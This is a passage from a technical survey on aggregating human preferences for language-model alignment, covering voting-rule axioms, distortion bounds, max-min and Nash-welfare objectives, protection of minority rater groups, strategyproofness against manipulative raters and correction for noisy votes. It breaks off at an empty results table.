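Training on majority labels gives linear models pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on which response wins each majority vote can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats in majority votes. In the first example, X scores 2, Y scores 1 and Z scores 0.

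The rule fills the ranking from the top down. Each place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward model could rank there without changing the places already filled or violating a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms and two others: a response that most raters rank first comes first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

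The rule is hard to use because the developer must know which response in each pair the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous. It also treats a 51% win the same as a 99% win. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result, not as a method that would outperform RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since proposed an algorithm that handles incomplete votes and cycles. The algorithm violated the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model did, but how to run it efficiently on many responses is still an open question.

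### Why RLHF might work anyway

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic tests. They answer that developers usually collect only one vote per comparison, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. Adding up win rates is then the same as counting majority wins, and the Borda ranking becomes the Copeland ranking. They prove that the reward model then recovers the Condorcet winner, or the full majority ranking, whenever the recorded votes contain one.

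The proof requires exactly one vote on every pair and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. If the votes favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, all three responses get the same score, even though the only vote on X and Y favoured X. Xiao and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since no ranking can agree with all three votes.

A more serious limitation is that the winner of the recorded votes may not be the winner in the population. In the first example, suppose a different random rater judges each pair. X wins both of its votes 36% of the time, Y wins both of its votes 40% of the time, and the votes form a cycle the remaining 24%, so Y is the recorded Condorcet winner more often than X. X would average 1.2 wins over many similar prompts and Y would average 1.4, so a reward model that generalises across those prompts would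 learn the Borda ranking again. The theorem shows how RLHF fits the votes on one prompt, but not how it would represent a majority of all raters.

Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority label when developers collect several votes per pair. If every rater provides a complete ranking and scores are unrestricted, this method satisfies Pareto optimality and the majority axioms, including the requirement to select the Condorcet winner.

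### How much average reward a method can lose

The axioms concern rankings, so they don't measure how much worse off people are when a method picks the wrong response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward a method achieves. They assume that every value lies between 0 and 1 and that a rater with gap Δ chooses according to σ(s · Δ), where s is choice sharpness. With unlimited votes but only one from each rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

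(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many responses. If raters choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, s is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The bound arises because the logistic curve flattens as the gap between two values grows. Suppose s = 4.6 and 18.7% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every head-to-head vote is a tie, because the curve compresses the minority's large gap much more than the majority's small one. Yet the special response has an average reward of 0.187, compared with 0.081 for the others. Since the votes don't reveal which response is special, a method based on them can do no better than pick at random. With many responses, it will usually pick one whose average reward is lower than the special response's by a factor of about 2.3.

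Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that the bound allows. Gölz and colleagues prove this by placing the logistic curve between straight lines. If R(y) is the average reward of y, then

win rate of y over y′ − ½ ≤ (s/4) · R(y) − (σ(s) − ½) · R(y′)

The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any policy, including the one with the highest average reward. The left side is therefore at least zero when y comes from the equilibrium policy and y′ from the best one. Rearranging gives a ratio of at most (s/4) / (σ(s) − ½), which equals the bound. The proof for Borda uses the lines twice, first to compare its winner with an average opponent and then to compare that opponent with the best response, so it gives the square of the bound.

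| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one vote per rater | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about s and s²/4 | can grow exponentially with s, or without bound |

(The approximations are for large s.)

A KL limit requires the policy to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. The guarantee for Nash learning still holds because both players have the same limit, so the equilibrium policy must still match the best permitted policy. A KL penalty gives the same guarantee against policies that are no further from the reference policy than the equilibrium policy is.

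RLHF fits its scores before the limit applies, so it may rank the permitted responses badly. Suppose s = 10 and there are three responses, Good, Fair and Poor. Good is by far the most common in the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never writes it and instead writes Fair and Poor about equally often.

| Response | Value to 99.9% of raters | Value to 0.1% of raters | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
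| Good | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Fair | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Poor | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

Fair would win 73% of the votes against Poor, but raters seldom compare the two directly. Against Good, Poor wins 0.10% of the votes and Fair wins 0.06%, because a few raters love Poor. The reward model therefore scores Poor above Fair. Without a KL limit, the policy would write Good, so this ranking would do no harm. With a limit that allows any mixture of Fair and Poor but hardly any Good, RLHF chooses Poor and loses a factor of about 100. Nash learning uses the direct comparison and chooses Fair.

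This example requires comparison data very different from the responses the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the data matches those responses, which is closer to common practice. The unbounded case arises when developers do not draw the two responses in a pair independently. The ratio also depends on where a rater's scale starts, because adding the same amount to all of a rater's values changes the ratio but not the votes.

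### What a minority gets

The guarantee from low distortion applies only to the average across raters, not to any particular group. The table shows which response each rule would choose without a KL penalty if 40% of raters rank the responses in the order Y, Z, X.

| Rule | If the other 60% rank them X, Y, Z | If the other 60% rank them X, Z, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning or Copeland | X | X |
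| Borda, with equally common responses | Y | X |
| A randomly drawn rater decides | X 60%, Y 40% | X 60%, Y 40% |

In the first case, Borda picks Y, the minority's favourite, because the majority also ranks it fairly high. In the second, the two groups have opposite rankings, so the minority loses every pairwise vote, and Nash learning and Borda both pick the response it ranks last. If the groups disagree this way on every prompt, the minority gets its last choice every time. Nash learning randomises only when no response has a majority against all the others, and it doesn't compensate a group for earlier losses. A KL penalty may keep some probability on the minority's favourite, but how much depends on the reference policy rather than the size of the minority.

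Xiao and colleagues argue that when raters split 60–40 between two responses, a language model should write the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, instead of always writing the majority's favourite. This has the same drawback as drawing a rater at random, since users often get the response meant for someone else.

Showing several responses at once would let users choose. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets the goal that a model showing k responses should beat any single-response policy with probability k/(k + 1), or two-thirds for two responses. Sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy may not meet this goal. In the first column of the table, the Nash policy would show X twice and win only 60% of the time against Y. Showing X and Y together would win 80% of the time against Y and 70% against X, if users pick their favourite and ties count as half.

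The screen-reader users in the running example are a permanent minority on questions about tables. They value response B, the table, at 0, but it wins 58.5% of the votes, so Nash learning without a KL penalty always produces it. A's average reward is only 1.17 times B's, well within the ratio of 3.0 that the distortion guarantee allows for values on this scale.

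## Protecting the worst-off group instead of maximising the mean

Since low distortion doesn't protect any particular group, a developer who has a reward model for each group may want to change how the objective combines the groups' rewards. Let R be the average reward that a group gets from a policy, over all prompts and all responses the policy writes. Three common ways to combine these averages are:

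- **Mean**: add up share · R over the groups.
- **Minimum**: take the lowest R. A policy that makes it as high as possible is a max-min policy.
- **Nash welfare**: add up share · log R over the groups.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, uses the logarithm of each group's reward, so doubling a group's reward counts the same whether the group starts at 1 or at 10. An extra point therefore adds more when it goes to a group that has little. Nash welfare only works if all rewards are positive.

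In the running example, suppose a policy writes A with probability p and there is no KL penalty. The majority gets 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p on average, and the minority gets 6p.

| Objective | Probability of A | Majority's average | Minority's average | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Minimum | 3/7 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Nash welfare | 3/5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.64 |

The mean is 2.4 + 0.4p, which is highest when the policy always writes A. The minimum is highest when the two groups' scores are equal, which happens when 3 − p = 6p, or p = 3/7. A KL penalty with β = 1 would leave the max-min policy at 3/7, because moving towards 50% would lower the majority's score by more than it reduced the penalty.

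The worst-off group is not always the minority. If the policy always writes A, the majority gets 2 and the minority gets 6, so max-min moves the policy towards the majority. Max-min also ignores group size, whereas Nash welfare gives A a probability of three times the minority's share when that share is at most a third.

Max-min can penalise a group for caring more. If the minority valued A at 60 instead of 6, the groups would be equally well off at p = 3/61, so the policy would write A only about 5% of the time. Maximising Nash welfare would still give 60%.

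### Fairness before and after the draw

The 3/7 comes from averaging over responses first and taking the minimum second. A developer could instead take the minimum first, scoring each response by its value to its worst-off group. A then scores 2 and B scores 0, so the policy that maximises the average score always writes A.

| Order | Formula in the example | Best probability of A |
|---|---|---|
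| Average over responses, then minimum | min(3 − p, 6p) | 3/7 |
| Minimum, then average over responses | 2p | 1 |

If the minimum over groups is taken for each response before averaging over responses, each response has a single score and the objective is ordinary reward maximisation. Without a KL penalty, some single response does at least as well as any mixture. If the minimum is taken after averaging, a mixture can beat every single response because it can give each group a response it prefers some of the time. The order matters in the same way for Nash welfare. If the logarithm is taken before averaging over responses, B scores minus infinity because the minority values it at zero, so the policy always writes A.

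Ethicists and economists have long disagreed about which order is fair. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi proved that if society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every member is, then those preferences must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with the case of two people who want the same indivisible good. The sum is the same whether one of them gets it outright or a coin toss decides, but only the coin toss gives both a chance.

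The philosopher John Broome gave a reason for preferring the coin. He argued that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that when a good can't be divided, an equal chance of getting it is a partial substitute. This supports the formula with the minimum outside, which uses expected rewards.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has argued for judging the distributions that people end up with. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels over outcomes. For someone who cares only about the worst-off, that level is the minimum, so they would take the minimum within each outcome before averaging. The opposite view averages each person's well-being over outcomes before taking the minimum, which can favour tossing a coin to decide who gets a benefit. A difficulty for this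 view is that the loser could then demand another toss for the same reason as before.

For a language model, the better order may depend on how often each person uses it. Under the 3/7 policy, a screen-reader user who asks 70 questions like this one gets about 30 usable answers, so the average reward of 2.57 describes their experience reasonably well, but someone who asks only one question gets a reward of either 6 or 0. Expected reward is also a poor guide if one bad answer does damage that later good answers can't repair.

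The average over prompts raises the same question. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and two groups:

| Model | Prompt 1 (group 1, group 2) | Prompt 2 (group 1, group 2) | Minimum of group averages | Average of per-prompt minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Even | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Taking the minimum across groups after averaging favours the divided model, while taking it before averaging favours the even one. Favouring the divided model assumes that each group's good answers make up for its bad ones. That assumption seems acceptable for tone, but it fails when a group gets good recipes and useless medical advice.

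### Two algorithms from 2024

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put the minimum outside both averages:

maximise, over π: minimum over groups of [ mean over prompts and responses of the group's reward ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. In the running example, the algorithm would push the policy towards B whenever the policy wrote A more than 3/7 of the time and towards A whenever it wrote A less often, so the share of A would hover around 3/7.

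They tested the method on the language model Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 playing two groups of raters with different tastes. GPT-4 also judged each trained model against the original. On one of three datasets, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained on pooled votes, with ten raters from the first group for every one from the second, won 55.1% and 45.1%.

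Most of that advantage comes from the lopsided data. When the pooled votes came from equal numbers of raters, the ordinary model's win rates were 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst case to DPO. (They abbreviate their method GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimization.) Their objective concerns how badly the policy fits each group's votes:

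minimise, over π: maximum over groups of [ mean DPO loss on the group's comparisons ]

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws a comparison and raises the weight of that comparison's group, by more when the loss is higher. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. Comparisons from small groups are drawn less often, so each one counts for more. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, which is the case if training changes only the model's last layer.

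The group with the highest loss isn't always the one that gets the least from the model. Take one pair of responses and a policy that doesn't know which group it is serving. If a group chooses A with probability q, its loss is

log(1 + e^m) − q · m

where m is the reward gap implied by the policy. Two groups' losses differ by m times the difference between their values of q, so they are equal only at m = 0. If the groups prefer opposite responses, moving m in either direction makes the worse loss higher. The best policy in the running example therefore writes A 50% of the time, and it would do so however strongly either group felt.

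Indifference can have the same effect. If one group chose at random and the other strongly preferred A, the worst loss would still be lowest at m = 0, even though writing A would please one group without hurting the other. A random chooser's loss is log 2 at m = 0 and higher everywhere else. Subtracting the lowest loss each group could reach from its actual loss would avoid this problem. Shirali and colleagues mention a version of DPO that minimises a form of worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best a group could get.

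Ramesh and colleagues mostly avoid such conflicts between groups by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. They show that, with this label, the worst-case objective has the same ideal policy as the ordinary one. The worst-case objective then matters when groups compete for a model's limited capacity, or when one group has less data or harder comparisons. It doesn't determine what the model should write when the groups must share a response.

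Ramesh and colleagues tested a worst-case version of IPO on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the training data paired a country's most common answer with another answer chosen at random. The method lowered the highest loss among the countries and narrowed the differences between them, mainly by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had ranked poorly from the start. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

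### When the worst-off group is also rare

If the reward models are perfect, a group's size doesn't affect a max-min policy. But a small group supplies few votes, so its reward model is less accurate, and max-min training relies on that model whenever the group seems worst off.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) measured this effect by varying the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. It compared MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group, with a model that learns features from everyone's votes and gives each group its own weights on them. A group's weights must still be learned from its own votes, but there are far fewer weights to learn than in a separate reward model.

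In one task, the models continued film reviews. The majority wanted short text, and the minority mainly wanted positive text but also preferred it to be fairly short. In the other task, the models solved school mathematics problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score, which could range from 0 to 1.

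| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so errors in the reward models lowered both methods' scores considerably. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared features then limited what the model could learn about the minority. The raters were simulated, and the groups were designed to share a goal, which favours shared features.

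Newer work replaces the hard minimum with weights that change during training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, start from a formula that turns the groups' rewards for one response into a single score:

(1/α) · log( mean over groups of e^(α · reward) )

As α approaches zero, the formula becomes the mean, and for very large negative α it becomes the minimum. It is applied before averaging over responses and prompts, so it follows Fleurbaey's order. Srewa and colleagues modify the formula by giving each group its own weight, based on its average reward in earlier training steps. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. Because the weights depend on these averages, the method partly restores the opposite order.

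They trained three small models to predict how different countries, or different groups of Americans, answer survey questions. Rewards from 0 to 1 measured how close the model's prediction was to each group's answers, as estimated by another model.

| Task and model | Training | Average over groups | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers, American groups, Llama 3.2 3B | adaptive weights | 0.499 | 0.285 |
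| Ranking answers, American groups, Llama 3.2 3B | minimum | 0.434 | 0.294 |

Here, using the minimum raised the worst-off group's score by 0.009 but lowered the average by 0.065. On the questions about countries, adaptive weights beat the minimum on both measures for all three models. With Gemma 2 2B, for example, they reached an average of 0.861 and a worst-country score of 0.843 when predicting how answers were distributed.

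Training on the minimum didn't produce the best minimum, possibly because of the order of averaging. Srewa and colleagues combined rewards separately for each answer during training, but evaluated the models by averaging each group's rewards over all questions and then taking the lowest average. Adaptive weights were not always better than training on the minimum. When Qwen3 0.6B predicted the distribution of American groups' answers, training on the minimum gave the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780.

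### Where each group's scale starts

All these methods compare one group's reward with another's. But as Liu and colleagues note, a group's votes reveal only the gaps between its rewards, so the zero point of its scale is a matter of convention. The choice of zero point can change which policy max-min selects.

Suppose we add a constant c to both of the majority's values in the running example. Every reward gap stays the same, and so does every vote. The two groups' expected values are equal when 3 + c − p = 6p, so the max-min policy writes A with probability (3 + c)/7. By choosing c from −3 to 4, a developer could get any policy from always B to always A.

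The proof by Shirali and colleagues mentioned in the opening section also relies on this ambiguity. It covers any rule that gives each response one score based on the values that the rater types assign to it. Adding a different constant to each type's values doesn't change how well they fit the votes, so a rule that depends only on the votes must rank responses the same way whatever the constants are. Its ranking of two responses can then depend only on the differences between the values each type gives them. If the rule also responds smoothly to those differences, it must rank responses by a weighted sum. The minimum and Nash welfare don't meet this requirement, because the constants can change their rankings. For example, adding 10 to the minority's values changes the response with the higher minimum from A to B.

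The same ambiguity affects a theoretical result by Mukherjee and colleagues. They identify the worst-off group as the one whose ideal policy is most random. But adding 10 to the majority's values would make the minority worst off without changing either group's ideal policy.

One reply is that the proof covers only rules that score each response independently of the alternatives. Shirali and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't apply to the Borda score, which depends on the alternatives. It also doesn't apply to a max-min rule that measures each group's gain or loss from a baseline, because the constants then cancel. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this by measuring how much better a person fares than if the model had chosen between the two responses at random.

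The baseline itself still needs a justification. In the running example, different baselines give very different max-min policies:

| Baseline for each group | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Its least favourite response | 14% |
| A random choice between the two | 50% |
| Its favourite response | 86% |

If we use each group's favourite response as its baseline, max-min minimises the largest regret. Each of these policies stays the same whatever constants we add, so we cannot use the votes to decide which baseline is fair. If someone thinks every group is entitled to at least what it would get from a coin toss, they have a reason to choose 50%.

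### Whether one group's point equals another's

Maximising the mean requires values to be measured in a common unit, though not from a common starting point. Suppose the minority values A at only 3, and its choice sharpness s is 2 instead of 1. Its members would still choose A 99.8% of the time, because σ(2 · 3) = σ(6). The next table shows how often a model optimised for each objective would write A, given different values that fit the same votes.

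| Change to the values | Mean | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 43% | 60% |
| Add 1 to both of the majority's values | 100% | 57% | 80% |
| Halve the minority's values and double its choice sharpness | 0% | 75% | 60% |

Changing the unit of a group's rewards completely changes which option maximises the mean. It doesn't affect which option maximises Nash welfare, because multiplying a group's rewards by a constant only adds a constant to their logarithm. The option that maximises the minimum depends on both the unit and the zero point. So the proof by Shirali and colleagues supports the mean only if all raters have the same choice sharpness, or if the developer knows how it differs between them.

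Other kinds of data could help. For example, a developer could ask raters whether a response is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia, and treat "just acceptable" as the same point on every rater's scale. People may have different standards for what is acceptable, but this assumption can at least be debated, unlike a constant that a training run happened to produce.

### Floors instead of a pure minimum

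A developer can also maximise the mean while guaranteeing every person or group a minimum average reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best policy under such floors also maximises a weighted sum in which the people whose floors are binding get extra weight. Setting the highest floor that everyone can reach together gives the max-min policy. In the running example, with its original values, this floor raises the majority's weight from 0.8 to 1.2 and leaves the minority's at 0.2. The weighted gaps, 1.2 × (−1) for the majority and 0.2 × 6 for the minority, then cancel, so the weighted sum is the same however often the policy writes A, and the floor sets that frequency at 3/7.

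With only one prompt and two opposed groups, a floor at the random baseline allows only a 50–50 policy. With more prompts, a group can lose on one and gain more on another. Suppose that on a second, equally common prompt, the majority prefers response C to D by 4 points while the minority prefers D by 1. A model that always writes A and C gives the majority an average gain of 0.75 over random choice and the minority a gain of 1.25. If the floor applied to each prompt separately, both gains would be zero.

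### Who counts as a group

Max-min policies also depend on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose the developer groups the raters in the running example by country, and every country has the same 80–20 mix. Each country's average reward is then 2.4 + 0.4p, so the minimum over countries equals the overall mean and the policy always writes A. Averaging within each country removes the difference between the two rater types before the minimum is taken.

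If no one has recorded the relevant groups, an algorithm can infer them from the votes, as in the methods An and Du describe. When Chakraborty and colleagues tried this with 60 simulated raters, the algorithm put every rater in the correct group after four rounds of assigning raters and refitting reward models. But the raters belonged to two sharply different groups and the researchers told the algorithm to look for two, while real opinions may not divide so neatly.

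Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate preference model to each of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, instead of grouping them. They described each response by 15 features and assumed that people's values were linear in those features. Policies that maximised average reward or imitated pooled votes left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting floors on individual reward removed the largest losses, but higher floors lowered the mean.

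Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. Individual floors therefore protect people whom no demographic category would pick out, but they let one unusual rater constrain the policy for everybody. The guarantees hold only as far as the fitted preferences are accurate, and a preference that the 15 features don't capture gets no protection.

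## Outlier raters and strategic raters

A floor for every individual gives one unusual rater a lot of power, and the developer may not know whether that rater is badly served, careless or lying. Two measures from statistics describe how much such raters can affect a rule's result. A rater's *influence* is how far that person can move the result by changing their answers. A rule's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of raters whose bad answers can move the result without limit.

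Suppose a panel of 20 raters compares A and B. Nineteen have a gap of −1, so they slightly prefer B, and one has a gap of +40.

| Rule | Result with one rater at +40 | Result with that rater at +400 | Bad raters needed to make A win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | +1.05 | +19.05 | 1 |
| Share of votes for A | 0.31 | 0.31 | 7 |
| Median gap | −1 | −1 | 10 |

The mean gap favours A, while the votes and the median favour B. One rater can move the mean by any amount, so a single bad rater can break it down. The same rater can change the vote share by at most 1/20, because the logistic curve flattens. The vote share stays between 0 and 1, so it never breaks down in the strict sense, but seven raters who always chose A would push A's share past 50%. The median breaks down only when half of the raters are bad.

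The minimum gives one person power in a different way. Suppose nineteen raters value A at 2 and B at 3, and the last rater values A at 40 and B at 0. Max-min penalises people for caring more, as the previous section showed, so without a KL penalty its policy writes A only 7% of the time. If the last rater claimed to value A at 2 or less, the policy would always write A. Raters can therefore gain influence by seeming badly off. If values are measured relative to a random choice between A and B, even a single dissenter who barely cares holds the policy at 50–50.

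### Careless, hostile or sincere

The +40 could come from a screen-reader user who can't use a table at all, someone who typed a wrong number, or someone who wants to steer the model. The mean counts the +40 in full in all three cases, while the median and the vote share limit its effect. Any rule that stops a liar from gaining by reporting +40 also stops the screen-reader user from getting more weight for a real +40.

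Votes contain even less information than reported gaps. A sincere rater with a gap of +40 and a hostile rater who has decided to promote A both choose A every time, so knowing who cast each vote doesn't distinguish them.

Other data can separate some of these cases. The developer can repeat questions to identify careless raters, and show the two responses in the opposite order to identify raters who always click the first one. Telling a sincere rater from a hostile one takes evidence from outside the votes. The developer could check whether the rater uses a screen reader, or see whether other screen-reader users agree, recruiting them independently because hostile raters can coordinate.

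Most preference datasets don't allow even the simpler checks. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they typically contain prompts, responses, votes and often timestamps, but don't reliably identify raters. They usually don't record what a rater had seen before, and often don't record how tasks were assigned.

### What one strategic rater can do

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a linear reward model to each rater and then maximise the sum. Averaging preference vectors, as in the Moral Machine study, works the same way.

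One of their examples has two raters and two responses. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth.

| Response | Brevity | Warmth | True sum of values | Sum if the first rater misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Terse | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the balanced response wins and the first rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the terse response wins and they get 0.75. The same misreport works against a max-min rule if the second rater values brevity and warmth equally, because it makes the first rater look badly off under the balanced response.

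The damage is far larger in another of their constructions, where all raters but one value the first response, and the last rater gets nothing from it and a tiny benefit from the second. The last rater claims to care enormously about a feature that only the second response has and nobody actually values. The second response then wins, and the summed reward falls from nearly the highest possible value to nearly zero.

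This construction relies on the honest raters having such weak preferences that their weights add up to no more than the largest weight one rater may report. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, the honest raters would easily outvote the strategic one. However, rescaling would also discard differences in how strongly people feel, and it would not fix the first example, where the terse response would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

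Pooled votes are harder to exploit. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under linear values and a matching mix of prompts, a model trained on pooled votes serves each person as well as a system that draws a random rater for every prompt and follows that rater's vote. In that system, raters have no reason to vote for the response they like less, because their vote might decide the answer. So training on pooled votes is strategyproof if raters always choose the response they value more. If their choices are noisy, they can still gain by voting strategically. An honest rater with a gap of −1 votes for A 27% of the time, and could help B by never voting for A.

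Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random rater, which gives this protection, can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. They also prove that the worst case is a small group with much at stake against a mildly opposed majority. The running example has this structure. If the system followed a random rater who always chose their favourite, it would write A 20% of the time, and the average reward would be 2.48, less than the 2.6 from tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.

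Their result also concerns a model that chooses between two responses with the fitted probability. With three or more responses and a weak KL penalty, the policy mostly writes the response with the highest Borda score, and raters can manipulate that score by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked the responses X, Y, Z, but Y had the highest Borda score. X would win if a little over a third of that majority pretended to prefer Z to Y.

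### Why full strategyproofness is expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof training method can do k times worse than the best policy. Their proof treats a training method as an election.

Any election with at least three candidates can be recast as a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater whose reward function values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost nothing. The training method elects a candidate by picking a response. If raters can't gain by misreporting their values, voters can't gain by misreporting their rankings, so the method gives a strategyproof voting rule.

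The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite. With 20 raters, a dictatorship can elect a response with a total value of about 1 when another has a total value of about 20. This can happen if the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule under which only two candidates can ever win, but such a rule does badly when nobody values either of them.

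Randomness doesn't help in the worst case. A later theorem by Allan Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule with randomness must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed candidates. If all 20 raters have different favourites but share the same second choice, picking a random rater's favourite gives that rater a utility of 1 and the others almost nothing, whereas the shared second choice gives everyone nearly 1. A method can find such compromises only if raters report how much they value their second choices, and raters then have a reason to understate that value.

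### The median of the raters' models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem. Their method fits a linear reward model to each rater, takes the median of each weight across raters, and chooses the policy that does best under the median weights. To allow for estimation error, it judges each policy by its lowest reward over the range of plausible medians.

The key assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction of its median weight, so only the sign of the median matters. If a rater who wants more warmth reports a larger positive weight, the sign stays the same, and reporting a negative weight could only change it from positive to negative. So if the developer knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by misreporting.

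In practice the developer estimates the weights from a limited number of votes, so a rater may still gain by misreporting. The bound on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per rater, so four times as many votes halve it. The bound requires each rater's comparisons to cover all the features that any policy might change, because a strategic report could push the policy anywhere.

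The assumption that features are independent often fails for real responses. More detail usually makes a response longer, so a rater who wants brevity may gain by claiming to dislike detail.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the method approaches the highest average reward as raters and votes increase. This requires the median weight to approach the mean weight, as it does when raters are spread symmetrically around the mean. The running example does not meet this condition, because the median gap is −1 and the mean gap is +0.4 however many raters take part. The median protects the result from raters who lie because it ignores how far the minority is from everyone else.

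Other approaches accept a weaker guarantee or reward honesty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves only a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting under its proportional method. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls a scheme truthful if raters gain more influence or payment over the whole period by reporting honestly than by misreporting.

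*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that can elicit honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. One of them, output agreement, pays raters for matching each other, which could reward raters in a minority for voting against their own interest. In the running example, A is better for a screen-reader user, but they would match a random rater's vote 41.5% of the time by choosing A and 58.5% of the time by choosing B.

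### Training on votes that may be wrong

Many methods for unreliable votes assume errors rather than strategy. Suppose chance reverses a known share ε of the votes. If the true vote share is p, the recorded share is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which the developer can solve for p:

p = (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Because the log loss is a straight line in the vote, the same correction works on the loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains:

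corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · loss on the recorded vote − ε · loss on the reversed vote ] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.5, the votes are pure noise and the formula divides by zero. At lower values, the formula removes small minorities along with errors. If 19 raters always choose B and one always chooses A, a developer who assumes that 5% of votes are wrong will correct A's share from 5% to zero.

That formula treats every vote alike. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) presents a method, RW-DPO, that tries to find the wrong votes. It gives each vote a weight between 0 and 1. A vote with weight 1 counts in full, one with weight ½ is ignored, and one with weight 0 counts for the other response. RW-DPO first trains a policy with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of votes that the policy strongly contradicts, and trains again with the new weights.

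They tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 19,852 comparisons, after reversing some of the votes at random. Another model judged how often each policy's responses beat those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original votes.

| Method | No votes reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
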